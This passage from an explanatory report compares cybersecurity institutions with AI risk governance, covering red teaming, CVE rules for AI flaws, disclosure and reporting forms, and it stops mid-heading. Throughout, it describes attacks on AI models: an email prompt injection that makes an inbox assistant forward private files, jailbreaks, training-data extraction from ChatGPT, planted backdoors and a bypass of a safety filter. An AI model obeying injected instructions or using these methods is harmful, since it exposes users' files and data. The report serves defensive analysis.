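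*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) applies lessons from cybersecurity to alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. These lessons include containment and recovery, because defenders should expect any system to fail eventually. The case for outside controls is especially strong for AI models that work on biological data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models can't recognize a user's intent or refuse a request. Most of the protection has to come from controls on who may use them, what data developers train them on and what users do with them.

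The comparison is more useful for checking than for recovery. A hospital can restore its records from a backup after a cyberattack, but deaths in an epidemic are permanent. Planning for a breach in biology should therefore mostly mean adding checks between a dangerous design and a finished pathogen, and watching for outbreaks in case those checks fail.

### Gaps between AI and software

New institutions could make matters worse by separating people who need to work together. For example, an attacker might send an email with hidden instructions that make an AI assistant with access to the user's inbox forward private files. An AI body might blame the software that gave the assistant so much access, while a software body might blame the model for following the instructions. Cattell and colleagues classify such attacks differently depending on what the system does. Two bodies would also compete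 for the few people who understand both models and networks. Sinha and colleagues want existing security teams to take responsibility for AI largely for reasons like these, and people RAND interviewed already found the number of government contacts confusing.

Supporters can reply that an AI institution need not be a separate organisation. Mitch and colleagues suggest that AI companies could share warnings through a special group inside the information-technology industry's existing centre, and that one federal agency should be their main contact. Their federal authorisation model would extend FedRAMP. Cattell and colleagues would allow the auditors that governments already plan to use to serve as referees too. They also note that the standard list of software weaknesses grew out of several separate projects, so AI's competing lists of harms may merge too.

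This answer works well when an attacker is involved, because both kinds of specialist could work on the same report. It is less complete for failures such as bias or bad medical advice. CISA's AI playbook excludes safety and fairness, and a new AI unit inside CISA would not change that unless it also had a wider remit and staff who can judge such harms. But the existing system already leaves out these failures, so a separate body for them would still reduce the gaps, provided that it and the security agencies forwarded reports meant for each other.

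## The view that cybersecurity is a misleading model for AI risk

The previous two views assume that cybersecurity has something worth extending or copying. Critics doubt this for two reasons, which are often conflated. One is that many AI harms are so unlike break-ins that even excellent security institutions would miss them. The other is that security institutions have done badly at their own job. Someone can accept the first reason and still admire how banks deal with intruders. Those who accept only the second may want AI companies to study how security standards failed.

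### Misuse that breaks no rule

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that people usually can't say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how others will use it. Phishing emails, for example, trick people into opening something harmful. In the pair's small tests, language models wrote persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But such an email might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model isn't given. A developer could reliably stop the model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails.

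Disinformation raises the same problem. Even if a model refused to write anything false, a propagandist could ask it to summarise true news stories and then add the misleading context themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading material increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

A jailbreak resembles a break-in because the user gets past a safeguard, which the developer can then try to repair. In the phishing example no safeguard has failed, so there is nothing to patch. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also think developers can catch abusers more easily by reviewing an account's whole history than by judging each request alone. Their argument counts against treating all misuse as a vulnerability in the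 model, but not against borrowing from cybersecurity in general, since security teams have used email scanners for decades.

The essay allows a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. This seems right, and the balance has probably shifted toward the model since 2024, because many models now work as agents. An agent that writes the email, makes the attachment and sends both has much more information about the crime than a chatbot that only writes the text. The problem is smaller but remains, because an attacker can still divide the work among several agents or accounts.

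### Failures that people dispute

Red teams work best when everyone can agree that they have found a flaw, according to Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society. Some of the institute's researchers had watched the public contest at DEF CON that August, where more than 2,200 people worked through 21 challenges in 50-minute slots. Over a thousand submissions got a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, a flaw that left little room for dispute. Another challenge was to make a model say that some group of people was less "valuable" than others, which could refer to their importance, their rights or their moral worth. Testers who try to judge whether a model is fair may likewise never agree on what they have found.

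The organisers had also fixed the challenges in advance, so contestants couldn't discover a kind of failure nobody had thought of. Some contestants said this wasn't red teaming at all. But this limit came from the format the organisers chose, and a red team with a looser brief could search more widely.

Even a perfect test doesn't give rights to the people a model affects. If a red team shows that a benefits agency's model wrongly rejects claims, the claimants still need a way to appeal, and perhaps a say in whether the agency should use the model. Friedler and colleagues therefore want red teams to work alongside impact assessments, outside audits, public consultation and regulation. They also want organisations to set aside staff and money for repairs before testing starts.

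Much of this advice applies to ordinary software too, where a report that lists no flaws doesn't prove that a network is secure. The disagreement about standards is more distinctive to AI, since people dispute what a fair decision about a loan or a job would be but rarely whether someone who copied the payroll files broke in.

### Asking whether to build the system

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red teaming to the Prussian army's war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In the 2000s the US Army taught officers to use red teams to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. Majumdar and colleagues think AI companies have lost this purpose and mostly use red teams to look for bad outputs from models they have already built.

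Under one proposal, red teams would work at seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. Suppose a hospital wants a model to rank emergency patients by urgency. Testers who examine only the model might check whether odd wording changes the ranking. A red team at the idea stage would ask whether the hospital needs AI for this job, and what the system must never do. At the design stage, it would ask whether nurses might rely on the ranking too much. Later, it would check whether anyone would notice if the rankings got worse as the mix of patients changed. Such a team would need lawyers, ethicists and medical staff as well as engineers.

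Majumdar and colleagues nevertheless want AI testers to borrow more from cybersecurity. They recommend MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, CISA's approach to software testing, coordinated disclosure and safe harbour. They concede only in their conclusion that security practices may not transfer well, because AI systems behave probabilistically and their effects depend on the people around them. They haven't tried their plan on a real system. The plan would also require a company to give its red team unusual power, since testers can seldom cancel a product they attack.

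Other critics want to widen red teaming too. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) warn in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater", but they still see value in it. Data & Society's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and three public events, calls it an early and promising approach. Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead red teams that give early warning of new things attackers can do with AI. They don't trust developers to do this, because a developer that found a danger it couldn't remove would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

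### Sixty years of computer-security standards

The complaint about cybersecurity's record would apply even if AI brought no new kinds of harm. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, wrote the cybersecurity study in a series that Microsoft commissioned on how eight fields test their products. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* (2025), Baker traces the problem to the 1960s, when several people could first use one computer at once and defence agencies wondered how to keep secrets from ordinary users. Many experts wanted to set security standards and test systems against them. Baker calls the result "at best a partial success", though he knows of no better answer. He thinks this history may tell us a lot about how AI standards will succeed and fail.

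The US government's best-known attempt was the Orange Book of 1983, a set of criteria by which a centre at the NSA evaluated commercial products. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, tells its history as one of the people who reviewed it before publication. It sorted products into classes:

| Class | What the product had to do |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing, as it had not passed an evaluation |
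| C1 and C2 | Let users decide who else could read their files, with stricter controls and records at C2 |
| B1 to B3 | Also label information by secrecy and keep it from people without clearance, whatever its owner wanted |
| A1 | Also have a formally verified design |

The centre expected makers to start at C2 and move up to higher ratings, but few did. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above. Commercial customers didn't want the secrecy labels, and a Naval Research Laboratory experiment found that an email system built on such labelling rules was almost unusable. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 because too few people would buy the product.

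Makers and evaluators also disagreed about what the rules meant. A draft had named RACF, an IBM security product, as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 RACF got only C1, apparently because it didn't ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. An online forum about the criteria collected more than 2,500 entries, including one that defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators demanded design documents even for the lower classes, so makers hired people to write documents that their own engineers didn't use.

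In 1987 the government set a lower goal and told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The number of completed evaluations was between two and four a year until 1991 and reached 17 in 1994. Most large makers got their operating systems through C2 evaluation, and the features it required are common today. Lipner leaves open whether makers would have added them anyway.

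Other countries had set up their own schemes, and makers had to pass evaluation twice. In 1999 governments agreed on an international replacement, the Common Criteria. By then independent researchers were finding vulnerabilities in commercial products, and their work showed that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". Evaluators had checked features and paperwork, but attackers probably got in through mistakes in the code.

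In *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of his textbook, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson wrote that most people would now find it "quaint" to trust a device because a laboratory had tested it five years earlier for $100,000. Buyers increasingly asked how long and how diligently the maker would patch it. Anderson also thought that evaluation schemes had become a shield against liability, particularly in government and banking.

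This history is the strongest evidence against testing an AI model once, against a fixed list, and then treating it as safe. It is much weaker evidence against coordinated disclosure and patches, which developed separately and did some of what evaluation had failed to do. But AI companies can rely on disclosure and patches only if they can repair their models the way software makers repair code.

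The effectiveness of the rest of cybersecurity is also very hard to measure, according to Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's NCSC, in Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* (2025). Security chiefs struggle to tell their boards how much harm a new defence would prevent. Martin criticised regulation that reduces security to ticking boxes. Yet he thought harm would fall substantially if every organisation did five basic things, from identifying its most valuable assets to planning its recovery, though by his own account he would have trouble measuring the effect.

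The critics also need to name a field that has done better. Anderson describes American regulators who had about half a day of engineering effort for each medical device and reviewed only the paperwork. Before the 737 Max crashes, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing's own engineers take over much of the safety certification. In its summary of all eight studies, which shares its title with Baker's, Microsoft says that tests before release give strong assurance in fields such as aviation and nuclear energy. It also says that these fields' rules can be expensive and slow to change, while cybersecurity adapts more easily. This trade-off is real, although Microsoft has a reason to stress the cost of strict rules, since it would have to obey any that applied to AI.

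### Slow talks between governments

Governments have also struggled to agree on how to behave in cyberspace. *Big Frameworks Won't Fix AI's Global Governance Gaps* (Freeman Spogli Institute, 2024), by a former South Korean delegate, recounts this history. The United Nations took up the subject in 1998, but its experts did not agree until 2015 that international law, including its principles for wartime, applies there. In the meantime, attackers hit power grids, nuclear facilities and election systems, mostly without punishment. The next group of experts failed to agree in 2017. The United States wanted to continue with a small group and Russia wanted all UN members to take part, so the talks split in two. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, delegates had trouble agreeing even on administrative annual reports.

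A different UN body moved much faster. Its forum on vehicle rules began discussing car cybersecurity in 2018 and approved Regulation 155, the first international rules on the subject, in 2020. Japan and South Korea soon adopted them, and in 2024 the forum extended them to scooters and motorcycles. The former delegate concludes that governments should add AI to existing rules for particular industries before they attempt a grand framework.

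The advice is sensible, but the two cases differ in incentives as well as size. Carmakers gain from a common standard because they want to sell the same car in many countries. In the other talks, states were negotiating limits on their own spying and sabotage. Rules for AI in cars or medical devices may therefore come quickly, while limits on the military use of frontier models may take decades. The record also offers little evidence about engineers, who can work across borders without a treaty, as Alibaba's engineer and the Apache volunteers did over Log4Shell.

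### Testing an analogy feature by feature

People use analogies to defend many different plans for AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, takes four technologies that people already offer as models and compares features that affected attempts to govern them.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
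| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Military as well as civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The answers for genetic engineering describe the mid-1970s, and the internet's low risk reflects how people saw it at the start.

The last row helps explain why nuclear rules worked better than rules on encryption. Governments can watch uranium and missiles, and only ten states have acquired nuclear weapons, although President Kennedy feared there might be as many as 25 by the 1970s. Encryption is mathematics and software, and when the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, determined users got it anyway and American companies probably lost sales. The restrictions also led designers to include weak "export-grade" options in their standards,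 and researchers were still finding vulnerabilities linked to them in 2023.

AI doesn't match any one of Vermeer's four cases. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which governments can track. But a trained model is a file, and once a developer has released it openly, controlling it is much like controlling encryption software. Vermeer therefore warns against rules that depend heavily on stopping the spread of software or model files, and concludes that the right comparison will depend on how AI develops. Four cases are too few, however, to show which features decided the outcome.

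The same exercise works for cybersecurity with three different conditions, which are that the harm needs an intruder, people agree that something has failed, and the maker can repair it. Theft of a model meets all three, so a developer can use ordinary security methods. A phishing email has an obvious attacker, but the useful repairs are in the recipient's mail system. Cybersecurity helps least with a biased hiring model, because the harm needs no intruder, people may disagree about the right standard, and the developer may have to retrain the model.

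### When a flawed institution is worth having

Defenders of cybersecurity reply that its institutions are still better than none. In *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, argues that security improved because people turned good practice into standards that could adapt, and that people can do the same for AI. A commentary on the security site PostQuantum says that although disclosure rules, CVE identifiers and outside testers often fail, they ended the reliance on makers' judgement of their own products. That is a real gain, because self-assessment worked badly among American health-care organisations and defence contractors.

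However, some institutions can do more harm than good. A company that relies on a certificate to protect it from blame has less reason to keep looking for flaws. The export rules left people with weaker encryption. Coordinated disclosure and bug bounties are safer to copy because they reward people for finding flaws and don't certify that a product is secure. If governments approve AI models, they could withdraw approval when the developer changes the model or someone finds a serious new flaw. Insurers' laboratories in Germany have withdrawn certificates as attacks on the products improved. Anderson found American laboratories more reluctant to do this, perhaps because they feared lawsuits.

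## Whether AI flaws can be reported and repaired like software flaws

Coordinated disclosure works for software because each step, from identifying a flaw to checking the patch, is fairly routine. Nearly all of these steps are harder for AI. Many AI flaws also have no patch, although security teams have dealt with a few flaws without patches for years.

### Which AI flaws get a CVE number

*On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), a slide deck from the institute that houses the CERT Coordination Center, examines what would follow if machine-learning flaws got CVE numbers. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) identified only one CVE entry about a machine-learning model as of September 2022, for Proofpoint's email filter. Several participants in the workshop behind that report thought AI flaws attracted so much attention that companies had a reason to keep quiet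 about them.

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, an organisation that assigns CVE numbers can't refuse one simply because a product uses AI. It should also assign one even if no fix exists. But many AI flaws, such as bias, don't qualify because they don't breach security. The rules also advise against assigning numbers to ways of evading an "inherently imperfect" detection technique, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or contains a specific mistake. That probably excludes most jailbreaks, because developers don't expect their safeguards to catch every harmful request.

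OpenAI (2025) can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations, which it asks people to report elsewhere. It also generally doesn't assign numbers to flaws on its own servers. In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA argues more broadly against assigning CVE numbers to models, because each number should identify a particular weakness that someone can fix. In its view, most attacks on models succeed because an application gave people too much access to a model that was working normally, so the application should get the number. Users couldn't act on a number that meant only that a model was open to attacks that work on every model.

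| AI case | CVE number at the end of 2026? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake in the software that loads or runs a model | Yes | Attackers can exploit it like any other software flaw |
| An application that lets a model leak private files | Usually, if customers run the application themselves | The application fails to protect data |
| A backdoor that someone planted in a model during training | Possibly | The problem is specific to one model, so NVIDIA would consider an exception |
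| A jailbreak | Usually not | Nobody expected the safeguard to be perfect |
| A biased decision or bad medical advice | No | It doesn't breach security |

These boundaries could still change. If a maker refuses to give a number to a flaw that is already public, a more senior body in the CVE programme must decide whether it is a vulnerability. The programme must also consider changing its rules if people come to agree about a new kind of "vulnerability-like" issue. In October 2025 a working group showed the CVE Board (2025) a draft playbook on when AI flaws should get numbers, and stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

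The people who would have to agree on wider rules have been dealing with the large number of ordinary software flaws that AI tools now find. More than 700 people registered for a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on this subject in July 2026, but participants reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme.

### Two hundred reports at DEF CON

Cattell and colleagues' planned trial of their reporting system took place at DEF CON in August 2024. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an openly released language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers deliberately wrote a model card with claims the model could not meet, and participants had to show that it fell short. They sent in 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

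Many participants came from computer security, where one working demonstration is usually enough to prove a flaw. One bad answer from a language model proves much less, because the model might answer the same question safely the next 999 times. The judges most often rejected reports because they gave a single example of a kind of failure the developers already knew about. They wanted evidence of a pattern, such as a whole category of harmful requests that got past the filter. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't report only the failures.

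This standard frustrated people at first, and the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then found that they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks after the first day. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his single examples and again when those payments ended, but he kept talking to the judges and learned to document general failures. He won $2,350, almost a third of all the prize money.

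People from security can quickly learn to report AI flaws, but those who did had judges in the room coaching them one at a time. McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a small scientific paper that needs peer review, and a company with millions of users could not give every reporter that much attention. They recommend filtering reports by the sender's record, as bounty companies already do, though this would make it harder for newcomers to have their reports considered.

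The judges also had to decide what counted as harmful. Some answers were dangerous only if the user had bad intentions, and some religious images are taboo in some countries but welcome in others. The judges could consult legal experts at the event, but a developer whose model gives advice on medicine, law and chemistry would need specialists in all three fields. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer who can't judge reports about some use of a model should consider prohibiting that use.

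The repair was often a change to the model card. For example, one participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, and the developers added a warning against using it for that purpose. McGregor and colleagues think this greatly reduces the chance that responsible users will repeat two earlier incidents in which lawyers filed court documents citing cases that chatbots had made up. That seems optimistic, because the model still gives the advice, and a lawyer who doesn't check whether a case exists is unlikely to read a model card. The developers also received examples of jailbreaks to use in improving the next version.

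### Scoring severity

CVSS measures damage to data and systems, so it gives strange results for many AI flaws. Suppose a hiring model marks down women's applications. It reveals no secrets, corrupts no files and stays online, so an analyst using version 3.1 must answer "none" to all three questions about damage. Those answers always produce a total score of 0, no matter how many women the model rejects. Version 4.0, released in 2023, lets the analyst note that a flaw could injure people, but the note doesn't change the base score.

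CVSS works better when an AI flaw does expose data, but it records only whether an attack needs special conditions, not how often it succeeds. Suppose an attack on a chatbot works once in 100 tries. If the tries are independent, someone who makes 300 of them has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The flaw is serious if attackers can easily keep trying, but much less serious if the developer notices and closes the account after ten tries.

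A scale for AI flaws would need to include the failure rate, how easy it is to try again, and the kind of harm. Academics who advised Longpre and colleagues on FLARE-AI also wanted to separate harm to individuals from harm to society. The two are hard to compare on one scale. For example, people will disagree about whether to first fix a model that gives one person lethal advice or one that makes a million loan decisions slightly less fair.

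### Finding who is responsible

Someone who reports a flaw in ordinary software can usually work out whose code is at fault. This can be harder with an AI product, which may combine one company's model with another's filter and a third's application. At DEF CON, the organisers had connected OLMo to WildGuard, a separate model meant to catch harmful requests. While judging the reports, they discovered that their setup was too permissive. When WildGuard caught a request, the system let OLMo respond again, with added instructions to refuse, but OLMo could still comply. Reports that seemed to be about one of the models were therefore partly about how the organisers had connected the two.

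One model may also be part of dozens of products. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads an AI incident team at the CERT Coordination Center's parent institute, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people often report a flaw to a single company without checking whether other companies' products share it. Her team responds mostly with ordinary coordination. It looks for other affected products, contacts their makers and issues CVE numbers where the rules allow. The institute set up the team in 2023 and presented lessons from its work in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*.

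Careful researchers can do some of this themselves. Before *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) was published, the researchers worked with the makers of all the affected products to put protections in place. They also sent advance copies to companies that might be affected, even where they couldn't confirm the attack worked. Another group had independently found the same vulnerability, which suggests that secrecy wouldn't have protected anyone for long.

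CVE numbers don't fit flaws that separately trained models share. Products get the same number if they share the faulty code, and otherwise should get separate ones. But two companies' models can share no code and still fail in the same way, because the companies used similar training methods and data. Giving each model its own number would add many entries to a system that already has too many, and would hide the fact that the models have the same problem.

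### The leak that OpenAI patched

In 2023 a team that included Google researchers got ChatGPT to repeat parts of its training data. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, about $200 of queries produced several megabytes of text, some of which contained real people's contact details. In the strongest test, more than 5% of the output was long passages copied word for word. Standard tests had suggested that ChatGPT almost never did this, because its later training as an assistant hid how much it had memorised.

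The disclosure went much as it would for ordinary software. The team recognised the problem on 31 July, sent OpenAI a draft paper on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the usual 90 days. It also sent drafts to the developers of five other groups of models. OpenAI patched the flaw, and the attack failed when a news site tried it, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*.

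But the researchers said that OpenAI could easily block their exploit without removing the vulnerability. The exploit was one way to extract the memorised text, while the vulnerability was that the model had memorised the text and could be made to reveal it. In the same way, a filter that blocks one malicious database command on a web form won't stop an attacker who writes the command differently. A programmer can repair the form itself, but nobody had an equally complete repair for ChatGPT.

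Later work supports the warning. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that undo a model's training as an assistant and recover thousands of pieces of training data. A developer that blocks one attack still has to deal with the other.

Sinha and colleagues thought better coordination might have kept the flaw out of models that Google released later. A shared reporting centre would help when the affected company hasn't heard of a flaw, but here some of the people who found it worked for Google. Someone at Google also had to turn their finding into a test and run it on each new model before release. A reporting centre can't do that, though it could publish the test and ask companies for their results.

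### Why many AI flaws have no patch

A programmer can often trace a software flaw to a few lines of code and change them. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted together during training, and engineers usually can't find and change only the ones behind a particular failure. Developers can train the model further to avoid the failure, but the model may then refuse harmless requests, and it may still fail when someone words the request differently. They can also filter the model's inputs and outputs. These measures often make a failure rarer without removing it.

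Some AI flaws can be properly patched because the fault is in the software around the model. If an assistant can send files to any address on the internet, its developer can remove that permission. Someone might still trick the model into trying to send the files, but the attempt will fail. Such fixes are the best argument for treating AI as software, and they apply to many of the most damaging attacks on companies. They don't help with bad medical advice, where the harm is in the words themselves.

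Developers also have trouble confirming that a repair to a model has worked. After patching a web form, an engineer can repeat the attack once and see that it no longer works. If a model fails once in 100 tries, there is about a 5% chance that 300 tests will show no failure. A developer who sees 300 clean results can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. If users make the relevant request 100,000 times a day, a rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble what users and attackers will type, but attackers will look for inputs the tests missed.

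### Living with flaws that nobody can patch

Defenders of the comparison with cybersecurity reply that security teams also live with flaws they can't remove. Their best-known example is Spectre, a group of processor flaws that researchers made public in January 2018. Modern processors save time by starting work that a program may not need, and the discarded work can leave traces that reveal secrets. Preventing processors from working ahead would have made them much slower, so browser makers separated websites from one another more strictly, other programmers added barriers around the most exposed code, and chip designers built some protections into later processors. Researchers kept finding new variants, but attacks became harder and most people went on using their computers as before. Spectre also got CVE numbers, although no patch fully removed it.

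The internet's routing system has an older problem. Network operators use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another which addresses they can reach, and its designers included no way to check these claims. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally diverted traffic to the site from much of the world for about two hours. Operators have since added filters, monitoring and signed records of which network may announce which addresses. The signed records catch many mistakes, but they can't show whether an operator is lying about the route traffic will take.

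These cases show that a flaw without a patch can be tolerable if defenders make attacks difficult and don't rely on one protection. AI developers can do the same by limiting what a model can access, combining several filters and closing the accounts of people who keep attacking it. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 0.1% of attacks will get past all three. But AI filters may not fail independently, because one trick might defeat all three if a company builds them from similar models.

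Spectre and routing flaws are easier to live with than many AI flaws in other ways too. An attacker needs considerable skill to use Spectre and may get little from it, while anyone with a chatbot account can try a jailbreak someone else has posted. Engineers also understand Spectre well enough to say which programs need protection. A routing failure soon becomes obvious, and operators can usually reverse it within hours. The reply is therefore convincing for AI flaws that do limited harm each time and leave a chance to recover, such as a support chatbot that sometimes insults customers. It is weak for a model that could give real help with a biological weapon, because a single success might cause a disaster.

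### Registering the kind of flaw

One way to deal with flaws that many models share is to register each kind of flaw separately from its instances, as cybersecurity already does. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, while CVE lists vulnerabilities in particular products. For example, one CWE entry can describe the mistake of passing a visitor's text straight to a database, and thousands of CVE entries can refer to it.

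The CWE list has begun to cover AI. According to Cisco, a July 2024 release added an entry for software that doesn't properly check what an AI model generates, and updated an older entry on recognition systems that can be fooled by altered inputs. Another entry, reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, covers software that lets untrusted material into the instructions it gives a language model. According to that entry, jailbreaks may have a different root cause and need a separate entry.

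For flaws in the models themselves, a single entry could cover a whole class, describing how the failure arises, which defences help and how to test for it. NVIDIA's objection would then be much weaker, since nobody would need to issue a new CVE number each time an old attack worked on a new model. Developers could also learn about a weakness before building a product that has it.

However, a hospital can't learn from a class entry whether the model it is about to buy has the flaw, or how badly. It needs results for that particular model, such as how often it failed a standard test and which version the testers used. A register of classes would be most useful alongside a public table of test results that developers had to update with each release. A separate identification number would still make sense where one model has a distinct problem that users can act on, such as a planted backdoor.

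### One form for many recipients

Even a clear list of flaws won't help if people don't know where to report them. In June 2026 Longpre and colleagues published a survey of 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Many AI researchers didn't know that these systems existed. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report, but there was little sign that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

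The forms also did not ask for some information that developers need. A model such as Claude comes in several versions and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products, yet most forms asked only for the model's name. Only two asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, which helps the recipient decide how quickly to act. Few gave guidance on reporting sexual images of children, although keeping or sending the images as evidence may be a crime.

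Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to address these problems, with advice from 49 people at 32 organisations. It accepts reports of every kind of AI flaw. A reporter first answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and stops. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

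The website then produces a report in a standard machine-readable format. The reporter can simply download it or choose which of dozens of developers, agencies and databases will receive it. By default the site keeps no copy, so it doesn't become a central store of unrepaired flaws for attackers to steal. By July 2026 FLARE-AI could send reports to the CERT Coordination Center's system, where staff can contact other affected companies.

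There is no good evidence yet that FLARE-AI gets more flaws fixed. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and Longpre and colleagues corrected problems such as unclear terms and missing "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later studies to measure whether people send more reports or developers respond faster. The form can't settle a dispute about whether something is a flaw, and it can't make a developer act on a report.

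It could even add to the overload. People at the CVE forum in July complained of duplicates, false alarms and reports with details that AI had invented. If someone sends a poor report to twenty organisations, twenty teams may have to read it. The standard format should make duplicates easier to spot, but each recipient will still need people who can judge whether the evidence shows a real pattern.

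### Who pays and protects the finders

A few developers pay for reports of AI flaws that aren't ordinary security bugs, but mostly for ways past safeguards against serious misuse. Anthropic expanded its bounty programme for model safety in August 2024, and OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a general way past its safeguards on biology and chemistry. Google's bounty programme covers three of its four types of prompt attack, and Google directs complaints about harmful content elsewhere. Mozilla's 0DIN programme accepts reports of flaws in any company's models.

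Bounties for finding bias are rare, although Twitter ran one in 2021 for its image-cropping software. The Allen Institute's bounties at DEF CON came closest to covering every kind of flaw, but they lasted only two days.

Legal protection is also uneven. In 2024 OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, but many developers promise protection only for security research. Someone who tests a chatbot for bad medical advice may therefore have less protection than someone who tries to break into the company's servers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a better reporting form doesn't settle whether researchers could face legal trouble for what they report.

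## What red teams and automated tests can establish

Outsiders' reports of flaws often reach a developer after it has released the model. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs evidence earlier. Most of that evidence comes from red teams, who try to make the model misbehave, and automated tests, which run it through set tasks. If either finds a serious failure, the regulator has firm grounds to act. A clean result is harder to interpret, because the testers may have looked in the wrong place or stopped too soon, or the company may have changed the model since.

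### Six exercises under one name

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, defined red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, but didn't specify which flaws to look for, who should take part or what should happen to the results. To see what red teaming involved in practice, Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on two versions of Claude, and the public contest at DEF CON in 2023.

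The purposes of the red-teaming exercises varied a lot. One of Anthropic's concerned risks to national security, but most had a broad aim, such as finding "harmful" behaviour of any kind. Organisers hoped a broad aim would lead testers to try many different things, but it often didn't, because testers who were short of time kept returning to whatever had already worked. The teams also varied, and each type had its own blind spots.

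| Red team | Usual conditions | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen experts, for example in medicine, law or national security | Plenty of time, and sometimes a version of the model without safeguards | Risks outside the chosen specialities |
| Crowds of paid workers or volunteers | A time limit, and access only through a programming interface | Harms that take a long time to produce |
| Other language models | Usually full access to the model's internals | Harms that the scoring software never learned to recognise |

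Companies had no common standard for reporting what they found. Only three of the six exercises led to public examples of the harmful behaviour, and only one led to the release of a full set of 38,961 attacks. Anthropic kept its national security findings private because it thought them too sensitive to publish. Companies usually disclosed what they had paid crowdworkers, but not what they had spent on experts. A regulator might read that two models had both been red teamed without knowing whether specialists had spent months testing one while volunteers had spent an afternoon testing the other.

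Six exercises are a small sample, and Feffer and colleagues found them by searching public reports, so the sample doesn't show what companies did in private. But a regulator without the power to demand more would see only the same public reports. Feffer and colleagues propose questions that organisers should answer before, during and after an exercise. The questions cover which version of the model the team will test, which safeguards are already in place, how much risk is acceptable, whether the team's resources match those of a real adversary, and who has to fix the problems it finds. Answering them would take a developer little effort, and the answers would help a regulator recognise a weak exercise, though they wouldn't improve it.

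### What Microsoft's red team learned

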